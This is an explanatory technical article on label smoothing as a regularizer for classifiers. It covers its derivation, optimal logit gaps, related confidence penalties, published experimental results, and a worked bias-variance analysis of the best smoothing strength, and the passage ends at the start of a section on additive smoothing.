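# Label smoothing as a regularizer: what softened targets constrain, what they cost, and when one smoothing strength is best

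## What label smoothing changes in training

Label smoothing changes the targets used to train classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Ordinarily, the target for each training example puts all of the probability on the example's label. With label smoothing, the target puts slightly less there and shares the rest equally among all the classes. Practitioners usually describe the technique as a regularizer, meaning that it keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The practitioner chooses the smoothing strength, which is the amount of probability shared. Most published recipes set it to 0.1, but there is little theory to explain why that should be the right amount.

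### Classifiers, logits and cross-entropy

Take a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. For each photograph it computes ten raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

f_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k and f_k is the probability the model gives to class k. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all ten leaves every probability unchanged.

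Training compares these probabilities with a target q, also a list of ten probabilities. The target is usually one-hot, with 1 on the labelled class and 0 on all the others. The cross-entropy loss, −Σ_k q_k log f_k, measures the mismatch. With a one-hot target, it reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the labelled class. The loss is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, 0.51 if it is 0.6, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training set.

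The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is f_k − q_k, the model's probability for class k minus its target. Training therefore raises a logit when the probability is below the target and lowers it when the probability is above, stopping only when the two are equal. With a one-hot target they are never equal, because the softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only if the labelled logit exceeds the others by an infinite amount, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, identified two risks in this. A model that learns to give full probability to every training label may not do well on new examples, and a model with very large logit gaps adapts slowly because each component of the gradient lies between −1 and 1.

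### Overfitting, regularizers and noisy labels

The first of those dangers is overfitting, which means fitting the training data more closely than the pattern behind them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares it to a student who memorises the answers to old exams. She gets full marks if the questions are repeated but may freeze if they are new, while a classmate who memorises poorly but spots patterns well might get 90% either way. Underfitting is the opposite failure, in which the model does badly even on the training data. Researchers estimate how well a model will do on new data by testing it on a test set kept out of training. They should choose settings such as the smoothing strength on a separate held-back validation set, because a strength tuned on the test set can look better than it is.

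"Regularizer" once meant only a penalty term added to the loss, but the word now has a broader meaning. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a 2017 taxonomy of regularization methods, cites a standard textbook definition that covers any change to a learning algorithm meant to lower its test error but not its training error. The paper describes even that definition as slightly too narrow.

Statisticians describe a regularizer's effect in terms of bias and variance. Suppose we train the same network many times, each time on a fresh random sample of photographs, and record the probability it gives to "cat" for one particular picture. The variance measures how widely those probabilities spread around their average, and the bias is the gap between that average and the true probability. Most regularizers reduce variance but add some bias. Label smoothing clearly adds bias, because it pulls every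 prediction towards equal probabilities whatever the picture shows, but how much variance it removes is harder to determine and depends on the model and the data.

There is also more than one way to measure success on new data. Test error is the share of wrong predictions, where the prediction is the class with the highest probability. Test loss is the average cross-entropy on unseen data, computed with ordinary unsmoothed labels. A model that puts 0.6 on the right class and one that puts 0.99 on it are both correct, but their losses differ by a factor of about fifty. Label smoothing acts directly on confidence, so it can easily change the test loss without changing any predictions.

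Finally, labels can be wrong. The noise rate ρ is the probability that a training label names the wrong class, and the clean rate is a = 1 − ρ. If annotators mislabel one photograph in twenty, ρ is 0.05 and a is 0.95. A network that memorises its training set also memorises those mistakes, and one-hot targets train it to be almost certain of them.

### The smoothed target

Write α for the smoothing strength, the share of each one-hot target that the uniform distribution replaces, and K for the number of classes. The smoothed target is then

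- 1 − α + α/K on the labelled class
- α/K on every other class.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing adds 0.1/10 = 0.01 to every class. The labelled class also keeps 0.9, so its target is 0.91, while the other nine have targets of 0.01, and all ten sum to 1. The Keras documentation for *loss_categorical_crossentropy* gives the same rule for a smoothing value of 0.1.

Some authors work instead with the target confidence p, the probability that the smoothed target puts on the labelled class. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, give the label p and each other class (1 − p)/(K − 1). The two descriptions cover the same targets, and the conversion is

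p = 1 − α + α/K, or equivalently α = (1 − p) · K/(K − 1).

Software is split in the same way. In RETURNN's *frontend.label_smoothing*, part of a neural-network toolkit, a smoothing of 0.1 leaves exactly 0.9 on the label, where Keras would leave 0.91 in the ten-class case. The mismatch is trivial with a thousand classes and serious with two:

| Classes (K) | Label's share at α = 0.1 | Each other class at α = 0.1 | α that leaves p = 0.9 on the label |
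|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 0.1001 |

Szegedy and colleagues offered two ways to read the smoothed target. One treats it as the average target under a known rate of random label noise, where each label is kept with probability 1 − α and otherwise replaced with a class drawn uniformly from all K. Because the draw can return the original label, the label changes with probability α(K − 1)/K, which equals 1 − p and is 9% in the ten-class example.

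Their other reading splits the loss into two parts:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy with the one-hot target + α × cross-entropy with the uniform distribution.

The uniform part of the loss penalizes extreme confidence, because it becomes large whenever the model gives some class a probability near zero. Label smoothing is therefore a regularizer even in the older, narrow sense of a penalty added to the loss. The penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss is α/(1 − α), or one ninth at α = 0.1. With this penalty, the loss on each example is lowest at a finite gap between the labelled logit and the rest.

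### Where the method came from

Keeping targets away from 0 and 1 is a much older idea than the name "label smoothing". Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, noted that their output units could not reach 0 or 1 without infinitely large weights, so they typically trained towards 0.1 and 0.9. They used squared error rather than cross-entropy, and their outputs did not have to sum to 1, but their motive was close to the modern one.

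Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in its present form in December 2015, as one of several improvements to Inception, an image-recognition network. Their formula allows any fixed distribution over the classes. They proposed using the overall frequencies of the labels, but in their experiments they used the uniform distribution, with α = 0.1, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reported that smoothing lowered both top-1 error (the model's first choice is wrong) and top-5 error (the right class is not among its first five choices) by about 0.2 percentage points.

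In "Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision", label smoothing reduced top-1 error from 23.1% to 22.8% and top-5 error from 6.3% to 6.1%. The top-1 improvement amounts to about 145 of the 48,238 validation images scored. Smoothing added little computation, but the next change in the same table, splitting a large convolution into smaller ones, reduced top-1 error by 1.2 points. The paper reports results for only one smoothing strength, so the experiment is evidence that 0.1 beat 0 on that network but doesn't show how 0.05 or 0.2 would compare.

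Label smoothing soon spread to other fields, and *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) collected the early results. Smoothing reduced the word error rate of speech recognition on read Wall Street Journal text from 8.9% to as low as 6.7%. In English-to-German translation with a Transformer, it raised the BLEU score (overlap with human translations, where higher is better) from 25.3 to 25.8, but the model's perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, worsened from 4.67 to 4.92.

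### Where it is used now

The main software libraries have label smoothing built in. PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* takes a smoothing argument, and its documentation cites the 2015 paper for the definition. Smoothing is off by default in both PyTorch and Keras. Optax, a library for JAX, also has a function for it.

Label smoothing is close to routine in image classification. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tabulate eight standard training recipes from timm, a popular collection of image models, and six include label smoothing. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) and *Masked Swingers* (2026) both use a smoothing strength of 0.1 on ImageNet. Both also use Mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images and mix their labels to match. Mixing the labels also softens the targets, so label smoothing is not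 the only source of softening in these recipes.

Few of these papers explain their choice of strength. *FEA-SLT* (2026), on translating sign language, adopts 0.1 as standard practice and compares it only with no smoothing. The BLEU-4 score rises from 25.54 to 26.38, a useful gain, but the comparison doesn't show which strength is best. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) raises the strength from 0.05 to 0.1 when moving from ten classes to a hundred, because the finer task is said to need stronger regularization. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper doesn't test it. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, also fixes the strength at 0.1, but uses smoothing for calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right.

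Large language models are also classifiers, since at each step they choose the next token from a vocabulary that serves as their list of classes. But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, note that developers had not widely adopted smoothing for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. In their tests, smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, although the benefit was much smaller in the 3-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

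### Is there a best strength?

If label smoothing is a regularizer, it should be possible to use too little or too much of it. At α = 0, there is no smoothing to limit the model's confidence. At α = 1, every target is the same uniform distribution regardless of the label, so the network completely underfits, and its best prediction for every input is 1/K for each of the K classes.

The result between these extremes depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose two ten-class models make identical predictions, but one always puts 0.999 on its chosen class and the other 0.91, and each spreads the remainder evenly over the other nine. If both are wrong on 5 photographs in 100, the more confident model has a test loss of 0.46 and the less confident one 0.32. If both are wrong on only 1 in 100, the more confident model has the lower loss, 0.09 compared with 0.14.

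Chen and colleagues reasoned that if smoothing acts like a regularization term, there should be a trade-off between the model's freedom to fit and the constraint on it, and so an optimal smoothing strength p. They said no one had offered theoretical guidance for choosing p, and they derived its best value from the rate of label noise.

The expectation is plausible, but the regularizer argument alone does not establish it. Test loss could be lowest at α = 0, in which case any smoothing raises it. The minimum could even fall below zero, where the target puts more than 1 on the labelled class and less than 0 on the others, which is known as negative smoothing. The strength that minimises test loss may also differ from the one that minimises test error, as the translation result suggests. If the best strength is above zero, its value may depend on the amount of data, the noise rate, or whether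 the network memorises individual labels or averages over many similar examples. The published theories make different assumptions on these points and differ even on the sign of the best α.

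## How softened targets constrain a model's outputs

The smoothed loss is lowest at a finite logit gap that depends only on the smoothing strength and the number of classes. A few lines of algebra give the exact gap and show how much label smoothing leaves unconstrained.

### The loss as cross-entropy plus a penalty

In symbols, the two-part form of the smoothed loss is

smoothed loss = (1 − α) H(y, f) + α H(u, f)

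Here H(y, f) = −ln f_y for an example with label y, and H(u, f) = −(1/K) Σ_k ln f_k, where u is the uniform distribution. H(u, f) equals ln K + KL(u‖f). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/q_k), measures how far q is from p. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping them can change its value.

Because ln K is constant, training can change only the penalty KL(u‖f), which does not depend on the label and is zero when the model gives every class the same probability.

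The penalty is even simpler in terms of logits. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, rewrite the smoothed loss as

smoothed loss = −ln f_y + α (z_y − z̄)

where z̄ is the mean of all K logits. Label smoothing therefore keeps the whole of the ordinary cross-entropy and adds a charge of α for every unit by which the labelled logit exceeds the average. Widening the gap lowers the cross-entropy by less and less, while the charge rises at a constant rate, so at some point a wider gap costs more than it saves.

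### The optimal logit gap

To find that point, let g be the gap between the labelled logit and the others, and suppose the others are all equal. They are equal at the minimum. As Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, point out, the smoothed loss for a given f_y is lowest when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, whereas the one-hot loss is the same however they share it. The mean logit is then g(K − 1)/K below the labelled one, and the loss is

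L(g) = ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−g)) + α g (K − 1)/K

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(K − 1)/(e^g + K − 1) = α(K − 1)/K

The left side is the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes, and the right side is the total the target gives them. Solving for g gives the optimal gap:

g* = ln(K/α + 1 − K)

For ten classes and α = 0.1, the logit gap is ln 91 = 4.51, where 91 is the ratio of the two target values, 0.91 and 0.01. For 1,000 classes, it is ln 9,001 = 9.11. The gap is wider because the leftover probability is split among 999 wrong classes instead of nine, so each one's target is much smaller.

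| Smoothing strength (α) | Gap, K = 2 | Gap, K = 10 | Gap, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 5.29 | 6.90 | 11.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.94 | 4.51 | 9.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With negative smoothing, the charge becomes a reward that keeps growing with the gap, so the loss has no minimum.

The smoothed loss at the optimal gap equals the entropy of the target, not zero. In the ten-class example with α = 0.1, this entropy is 0.50, so a training loss that levels off at 0.50 indicates a perfect fit.

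The infinite gap at α = 0 assumes that nothing else limits the logits. In practice, most training also uses weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Guo and colleagues worked out the combined effect in a simplified model that treats the inputs to the final layer as free variables, with equally many examples per class and at least as many input dimensions as classes. The optimal gap is then

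g* = ln(K/(α + w) + 1 − K), where w = √(KN) · λ

Here N is the number of training examples and λ is the geometric mean of the decay rates on the final layer's weights and on its inputs. In this model, weight decay has the same effect on the gap as extra smoothing. With w = 0.05 and ten classes, the gap is 5.25 without label smoothing. At α = 0.1, weight decay lowers the gap from 4.51 to 4.05. The best smoothing strength may therefore depend on how much weight decay a training recipe uses.

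### The gradient on one example

The gradient with respect to each logit is still the model's probability minus the target. The table shows how the gradient changes as the gap widens, for one example with ten classes and α = 0.1. A negative gradient means training raises the labelled logit.

| Gap | Probability of the label | Gradient, one-hot target | Gradient, smoothed target |
|---|---|---|---|
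| 0 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| 4.51 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.992 | −0.008 | +0.082 |

The gradients with and without smoothing always differ by α(K − 1)/K, which is 0.09 here. Early in training this is a small fraction of the total gradient, so smoothing barely slows training. The smoothed gradient reaches zero at a logit gap of 4.51. At larger gaps it changes sign, and training lowers the labelled logit.

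This describes a single example whose logits can change independently of other examples. In a real network, all examples share the same weights, so a training step that brings one photograph's logits to their ideal gap may push another's past it.

### The confidence penalty and its relatives

A more direct way to discourage confident predictions is to reward high entropy. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did this with what they called the confidence penalty:

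loss = −ln f_y − β H(f), where H(f) = −Σ_k f_k ln f_k

Apart from a constant, −H(f) equals KL(f‖u). This is the divergence that appears in label smoothing, but with the two distributions swapped.

The order of the arguments matters most when the model is very confident. The label-smoothing divergence, KL(u‖f), weights all classes equally, so a single class with a probability near zero can make it very large. The confidence-penalty divergence, KL(f‖u), weights each class by the model's own probability, so a class near zero contributes almost nothing, and the total can never exceed ln K. With ten classes and a probability of 0.01 on each wrong class, the label-smoothing divergence is 1.85 and the confidence-penalty divergence is 1.80. If each wrong class's probability falls to one in a million, the label-smoothing divergence rises to 10.13 but the confidence-penalty divergence rises only to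 2.30.

The confidence penalty also produces a finite gap. If the wrong logits are again equal, the gradient is zero when f_y · g = 1/β. With ten classes, β = 0.244 gives an optimal gap of 4.51, the same as label smoothing with α = 0.1. If the gap grows past this optimum to 10, the gradient pulling the labelled logit down is 0.090 with label smoothing and about 0.0006 with the confidence penalty. An overconfident network would therefore take much longer to recover under the confidence penalty.

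Pereyra and colleagues tuned both penalties on several benchmarks, and neither was consistently better. In language modelling, the confidence penalty gave a lower test perplexity than label smoothing, 74.7 compared with 76.6. In recognising speech sounds, label smoothing had the lower error rate, at 21.6% compared with 22.0%.

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, placed the two methods at the ends of a continuous family. If t is a setting between 0 and 1, the penalty is

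J_t = [H((1 − t)u + t f) − (1 − t)H(u) − t H(f)] / (t(1 − t))

This penalty measures how much more entropy a mixture of the uniform distribution and the model's output has than the two have on average. As t approaches 0 it becomes the confidence penalty, and as t approaches 1 it becomes the label-smoothing penalty. They proved that it stays finite for every t below 1, even if the model gives some class zero probability. Only label smoothing makes the penalty infinite in that case, which they consider a drawback in text generation, where many words are impossible in a given position. But a softmax with finite logits never gives an exact zero, so the practical difference is how fast the penalty grows as a probability approaches zero.

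Their translation experiments compared members of the family after tuning. The scores below are BLEU, and the tuned strengths are converted to α.

| Task | No penalty | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Smoothing, tuned | Confidence penalty, tuned | Best of the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'14 German–English | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.7 (α ≈ 0.26) | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| IWSLT'14 German–English | 35.7 | 36.9 | 37.2 (α ≈ 0.33) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
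| TED talks, French–English | 35.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 (α ≈ 0.41) | 37.4 | 37.6 |

Raising the smoothing strength from 0.1 to its tuned value improved results by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Then changing the form of the penalty added at most 0.3 points. On these tasks, the strength mattered at least as much as the direction of the divergence, and 0.1 was too weak on all three.

### When the prediction is wrong

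The penalty α(z_y − z̄) applies to the labelled logit whether or not it is the largest, so when the model misclassifies an example, the penalty pushes down the logit that should rise. Zhou and colleagues split the penalty into two sums, one over the logits below the labelled one and one over those above it. They call the first "regularization" and the second "error amplification", because lowering the second sum increases the wrong classes' lead over the labelled class.

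Softening the targets has a smaller effect than the name suggests. For example, a ten-class model might assign probability 0.05 to the labelled class, 0.87 to one wrong class, and 0.01 to each of the other eight. With a one-hot target, the gradients are −0.95 on the labelled logit and +0.87 on the leading wrong one. With smoothing strength α = 0.1, they are −0.86 and +0.86, so training still corrects the mistake but closes the gap between the two logits about 5% more slowly. At that strength, training still pushes any misclassified example toward its label, since the label's probability must be below one half and its target is 0.91.

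Zhou and colleagues tested label smoothing's regularization and error-amplification parts separately on ImageNet with DeiT-Small, a transformer for images, without Mixup or CutMix. Accuracy was 74.21% with no penalty and 75.91% with label smoothing. The regularization part alone gave 75.98%, while the error-amplification part alone reduced accuracy to 73.63%. Removing error amplification from label smoothing therefore gained only 0.07 points, less than the variation between repeated training runs. The test also rescaled each part, so this difference isn't the exact effect of the removal.

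MaxSup, an alternative to label smoothing, penalizes the largest logit instead of the labelled one. The two methods are identical when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, MaxSup pushes down the logit of the predicted class. Over repeated runs, MaxSup reached 76.49%, compared with 76.08% for label smoothing. This modest but believable improvement suggests that the treatment of misclassified examples matters somewhat.

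### What "limits expressivity" means

Label smoothing penalizes a network for predicting with more confidence than the softened targets call for, but the network can still draw any decision boundary (the surface where its predicted class changes) that it could draw without the penalty. Label smoothing therefore limits the model's expressivity, the range of functions it can represent, only in a narrow sense.

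Dividing all the logits of any trained network by ten makes the gaps between them ten times smaller but preserves their order, so every predicted class stays the same. Any decision boundary that the network can draw with large gaps is therefore also available with small ones.

Smoothing also does not prevent memorisation. At any α below 1, the labelled class still has the largest target, by a margin of 1 − α. A sufficiently flexible network can match the smoothed target on every training example and so reproduce every label, including wrong or random ones. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, for example, it would assign each of those labels a probability of 91% instead of almost 100%.

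Weight decay can penalize a complicated boundary more than a simple one, but the label-smoothing penalty depends only on the outputs at the training examples. Two networks with the same outputs there receive the same penalty, even if one gives sensible outputs between the examples and the other does not. Pereyra and colleagues consider it an advantage that output penalties don't depend on how a network's weights are arranged, but this also means that such penalties don't directly constrain the function's shape.

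Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, gives a more precise account of what smoothing does limit. An information bottleneck is a summary of the input that keeps as much information as possible about the label for a given amount of information about the input. Kudo treats the model's prediction, drawn at random from its output probabilities, as the summary. The result needs two assumptions:

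- No input appears in the training set with two different labels.
- The model is flexible enough to give any probabilities to any training input.

Under these assumptions, a model trained with one-hot targets makes predictions that carry all the information in the label and nothing else about the input. As α rises from 0 to 1, this information falls steadily to zero. At each α, no summary of the input with the same amount of information can carry more about the label than the prediction does. With ten equally common classes, for example, the label carries 3.32 bits, and at α = 0.1 the prediction carries 2.60 bits, all about the label.

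Kudo trained networks on two image datasets with smoothing strengths from 0 to 0.9, and the results on the training images lay on the predicted curve. The first assumption proved necessary. On CIFAR-10H, where many people labelled each image, some summaries were better than any that uniform smoothing could produce, probably because uniform smoothing doesn't account for which classes look alike.

Optimality in this sense is a fairly weak property, however. Kudo notes that when no labels conflict, a summary that contains the correct label but is sometimes left blank at random is equally optimal. Nobody would expect such a summary to help on new data. The result gives α a clear meaning as a limit on information, but it concerns the training set and doesn't identify the strength that works best on unseen examples.

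### Which boundary training chooses

Label smoothing can change which decision boundary training reaches, even if it doesn't rule any out. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses this effect in linear classifiers, where each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. The analysis covers a broad class of convex penalties on the logits, including label smoothing.

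When a flat boundary can separate two classes perfectly, training with ordinary cross-entropy keeps increasing the weights, and their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest examples. The final boundary therefore depends on a few difficult examples. With a logit penalty, the loss on each example is lowest at a finite logit and rises if the logit overshoots that value. A linear model usually can't place every example exactly at the optimum, so training favors weights that cluster all the logits around it as tightly as possible.

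The main theorem identifies those weights. If the data are Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ once each input has been multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), the optimal weights point in the direction Σ⁻¹μ. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936. The proof has three steps:

1. The logits are also Gaussian, and for a given mean, a convex loss is smaller when their spread is smaller.
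2. Making the weights longer multiplies the mean and the spread by the same factor, so their ratio depends only on direction.
3. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest ratio of spread to mean, which is Σ⁻¹μ.

The same result holds for data of any shape if the loss on each example is quadratic and there are more examples than input dimensions. The label smoothing loss is only approximately quadratic, and only when the logits are close to their optimum.

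The smoothing strength α doesn't appear in Fisher's direction, Σ⁻¹μ. It changes the length of the weight vector, and hence the model's confidence, but accuracy depends only on the vector's direction. In theory, accuracy should therefore change abruptly when α first rises above zero and then stay nearly flat. If that is right, there may be no single best α for test error, even when there is one for test loss. With unlimited Gaussian data, ordinary cross-entropy training also gives Fisher's direction, so any advantage of smoothing must come from finite training sets, especially those that are perfectly separable.

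Beck and colleagues calculated how large the advantage could be in a model where one input direction carries the signal and all the others are noise. If the signal is free of noise, a classifier with any logit penalty generalizes perfectly once there are more examples than dimensions, while ordinary cross-entropy needs twice as many examples. Between those two thresholds, a very weak penalty causes grokking, in which the model first overfits and does well on new data only much later.

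When the signal is also noisy, the penalty improves accuracy only if the noise in the other directions exceeds a certain level. That noise doesn't affect accuracy with the penalty, but accuracy without it gets worse as the noise grows.

Experiments on real images tested the theory by training a linear classifier on top of a frozen network to tell planes from cats. Accuracy rose sharply with a small quadratic penalty and then levelled off, as predicted. But the experiments did not test label smoothing itself or train the whole network. The theory also assumes that every label is correct, so it doesn't cover how smoothing affects a model trained on mislabelled examples.

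### Effects on feature geometry

In a deep network, training also changes the earlier layers, which can lower the loss by rearranging the features, the numbers passed to the final layer. Late in training, the features of each class tend to cluster around their average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles from one another, a pattern called neural collapse. Every example in a class then has nearly the same logits, which makes a uniform logit gap easy to achieve.

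Guo and colleagues compared training with label smoothing (α = 0.05) and without it on three small image datasets, running each network for 800 epochs without data augmentation. With smoothing, the features clustered more tightly and the class averages were more evenly spaced, and both changes happened earlier in training. Smoothing also made the features and the final layer's weights smaller, which matters in theories of noisy labels.

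Guo and colleagues credit the even spacing for the lower test error they observed and suggest that excessive bunching is harmful. Smoothing increased both the evenness and the bunching, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Their explanation for the faster training is also only partial. They proved that smoothing lowers the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss near its minimum, and a lower ratio usually means faster convergence. But with ten classes and α = 0.05, the ratio falls by 0.45 from just under 10 according to their formula, which seems too small a change to explain much of the speedup.

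They also varied the smoothing strength. Test error followed a U shape overall but changed surprisingly little between 0.02 and 0.8. This resembles the plateau that Beck and colleagues predict for linear classifiers, although here the whole network was trained.

Bunching the features of each class more tightly can be a drawback when the features are reused, because differences between images of the same class may matter for another task. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several penalties, measured the spread of features within each class on the validation images, and then trained a linear classifier on the features to sort CIFAR-10 images. The loss of detail within classes can also affect distillation, in which one network is trained on another's outputs.

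| Training method | Spread within classes | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.331 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 81.0% |
| Penalty on the size of all logits | 0.314 | 72.4% |

Label smoothing lowered accuracy on the new task by almost seven points, even though it raised accuracy on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the reduced spread, but the last row doesn't fit that explanation. Penalizing the size of all the logits preserved more of the spread than MaxSup did, yet those features transferred worst.

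## The trade-off in its simplest form: estimating one set of class probabilities

For a single input, the trade-off can be solved exactly with school algebra. Suppose a dataset contains the same blurry photograph n times, and a different annotator labels each copy. The annotators disagree, and a randomly chosen one picks class k with probability θ_k. The model has to estimate these K probabilities from the n labels. Assume that it can give the photograph any probabilities, regardless of what it predicts for other inputs.

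Write θ̂_k for the observed frequency of class k, its share of the n labels. Averaged over the n copies, the smoothed loss is

−Σ_k [(1 − α)θ̂_k + α/K] ln f_k

This is the cross-entropy between the distribution in brackets and the model's output, so it is lowest when the two are equal:

f_k = (1 − α)θ̂_k + α/K

Training on smoothed targets therefore gives the same probabilities as counting the labels and moving each frequency a fraction α of the way towards 1/K. If seven of ten annotators choose "cat" and the other three each choose a different class, smoothing with α = 0.1 gives 0.64 to "cat", 0.10 to each of those three classes and 0.01 to each of the six classes that nobody chose. Smoothing with any α below 1 keeps the classes in the same order, so in this setting it can improve the probabilities but not the predicted class.

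### Variance and bias

A convenient measure of error is the squared distance Σ_k (f_k − θ_k)², averaged over all the sets of n labels that the annotators might have produced. The error for one class has two parts:

f_k − θ_k = (1 − α)(θ̂_k − θ_k) + α(1/K − θ_k)

The first part varies from one set of labels to the next but averages zero, because observed frequencies are right on average. The second part is the same every time. When the sum is squared and averaged, the product of the two parts drops out, which leaves

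expected squared error = (1 − α)²V + α²B²

V is the total variance of the observed frequencies. Each frequency has variance θ_k(1 − θ_k)/n, and summing over the classes gives V = (1 − Σθ_k²)/n. B² is the squared distance between the true probabilities and the uniform distribution, Σ_k (θ_k − 1/K)², which simplifies to Σθ_k² − 1/K.

Both terms depend on Σθ_k², the probability that two annotators, chosen independently, give the photograph the same label. If annotators rarely agree, the variance is high and the true probabilities are close to uniform, so smoothing can remove a lot of variance while adding little bias. If they nearly always agree, the reverse is true. Only the variance depends on the number of labels collected.

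### The optimal strength

Setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives −2(1 − α)V + 2αB² = 0, and so

α* = V/(V + B²)

The best smoothing strength is V/(V + B²), where the variance V is the error without smoothing and the squared bias B² is the error of ignoring the labels and answering 1/K every time. The error at that strength is VB²/(V + B²), which is smaller than either V or B².

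Whenever V and B² are both positive, α* lies strictly between 0 and 1. As α increases from 0, the error initially falls at a rate of 2V, because a small amount of smoothing removes variance in proportion to α but adds squared bias only in proportion to α². Reducing α slightly from 1 also lowers the error, for the same reason with the roles of variance and squared bias swapped. Negative smoothing can't help in this model, because it increases the variance and adds bias.

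The formula also shows that any smoothing strength between 0 and 2α* is better than no smoothing, and any strength above 2α* is worse. Ridge regression, the standard method of shrinking the coefficients of a linear model, has a best strength for much the same reason.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a published result. If one of ten classes has a true probability of 0.7 and the other nine share the remaining 0.3 equally, then Σθ_k² is 0.5, so V = 0.5/n and B² = 0.4.

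| Labels (n) | Variance (V) | Best strength (α*) | Error at α = 0 | Error at α = 0.1 | Error at α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.409 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.111 | 0.0500 | 0.0445 | 0.0444 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0081 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0044 | 0.0005 |

With ten labels, the usual strength of 0.1 happens to be nearly optimal and lowers the error from 0.050 to 0.044. With 100 labels it raises the error by about 60%, and with 1,000 it makes the error almost nine times as large. In this example, 0.1 lowers the error only up to 23 labels. Beyond that, the bias it adds towards uniform outweighs the noise it removes.

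The benefit of choosing α well shrinks as fast as α* does. At n = 100, the best possible smoothing removes only about 1% of the error.

The first row is closest to ordinary training, in which each photograph usually has one label. With n = 1, the best target confidence p is exactly Σθ_k², the rate at which two annotators would agree. The standard recipe for ten classes, with p = 0.91, would then be ideal for photographs on which two annotators agree 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues' model of corrupted labels leads to the same algebra, with the rate of clean labels in place of the agreement rate. But the rule assumes that the model learns nothing about one photograph from the others, and such a model would be useless on new images.

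### Why log loss makes zero smoothing worse

Squared error is only slightly increased by estimating a probability as 0 when it should be 0.03. But log loss, the cross-entropy used for test loss, is infinite if an estimate gives zero probability to a class that can occur. Observed frequencies do this for every such class missing from the sample, as Mourtada (2025) points out in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*.

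In the ten-class example, any particular rare class has a 71% chance of being absent from ten labels, so about 21% of new labels would belong to a class to which the model gives zero probability. With 100 labels the figure is only 1%, but the expected loss is infinite for any finite n. Chen and colleagues call avoiding this divergence the foremost benefit of label smoothing, though a minor one. A real network's logits are finite, so its loss is very large rather than infinite.

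The table compares the two measures at n = 10. It shows log loss as the average excess over 1.27, the entropy of the true probabilities, which is the lowest expected log loss any model can achieve. These figures also come from original calculations.

| Smoothing strength (α) | Expected squared error | Expected excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.67 |
| 0.11 | 0.044 | 0.22 |
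| 0.27 | 0.056 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.113 | 0.22 |

Log loss is lowest at about α = 0.27, more than twice the best strength for squared error. At α = 0.27, squared error is worse than with no smoothing. The two measures have the same best strength only in special cases, such as n = 1. With a single label, a new label matches it with probability Σθ_k², so log loss, like squared error, is lowest when the target confidence equals this agreement rate.

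### Additive smoothing

Statisticians have corrected raw frequencies in this way for two centuries. Additive smoothing pretends that every class turned up c more times than it really did, where c is called a pseudocount. If class k has N_k of the n labels, the estimate is

f_k = (N_k + c)/(n + Kc)

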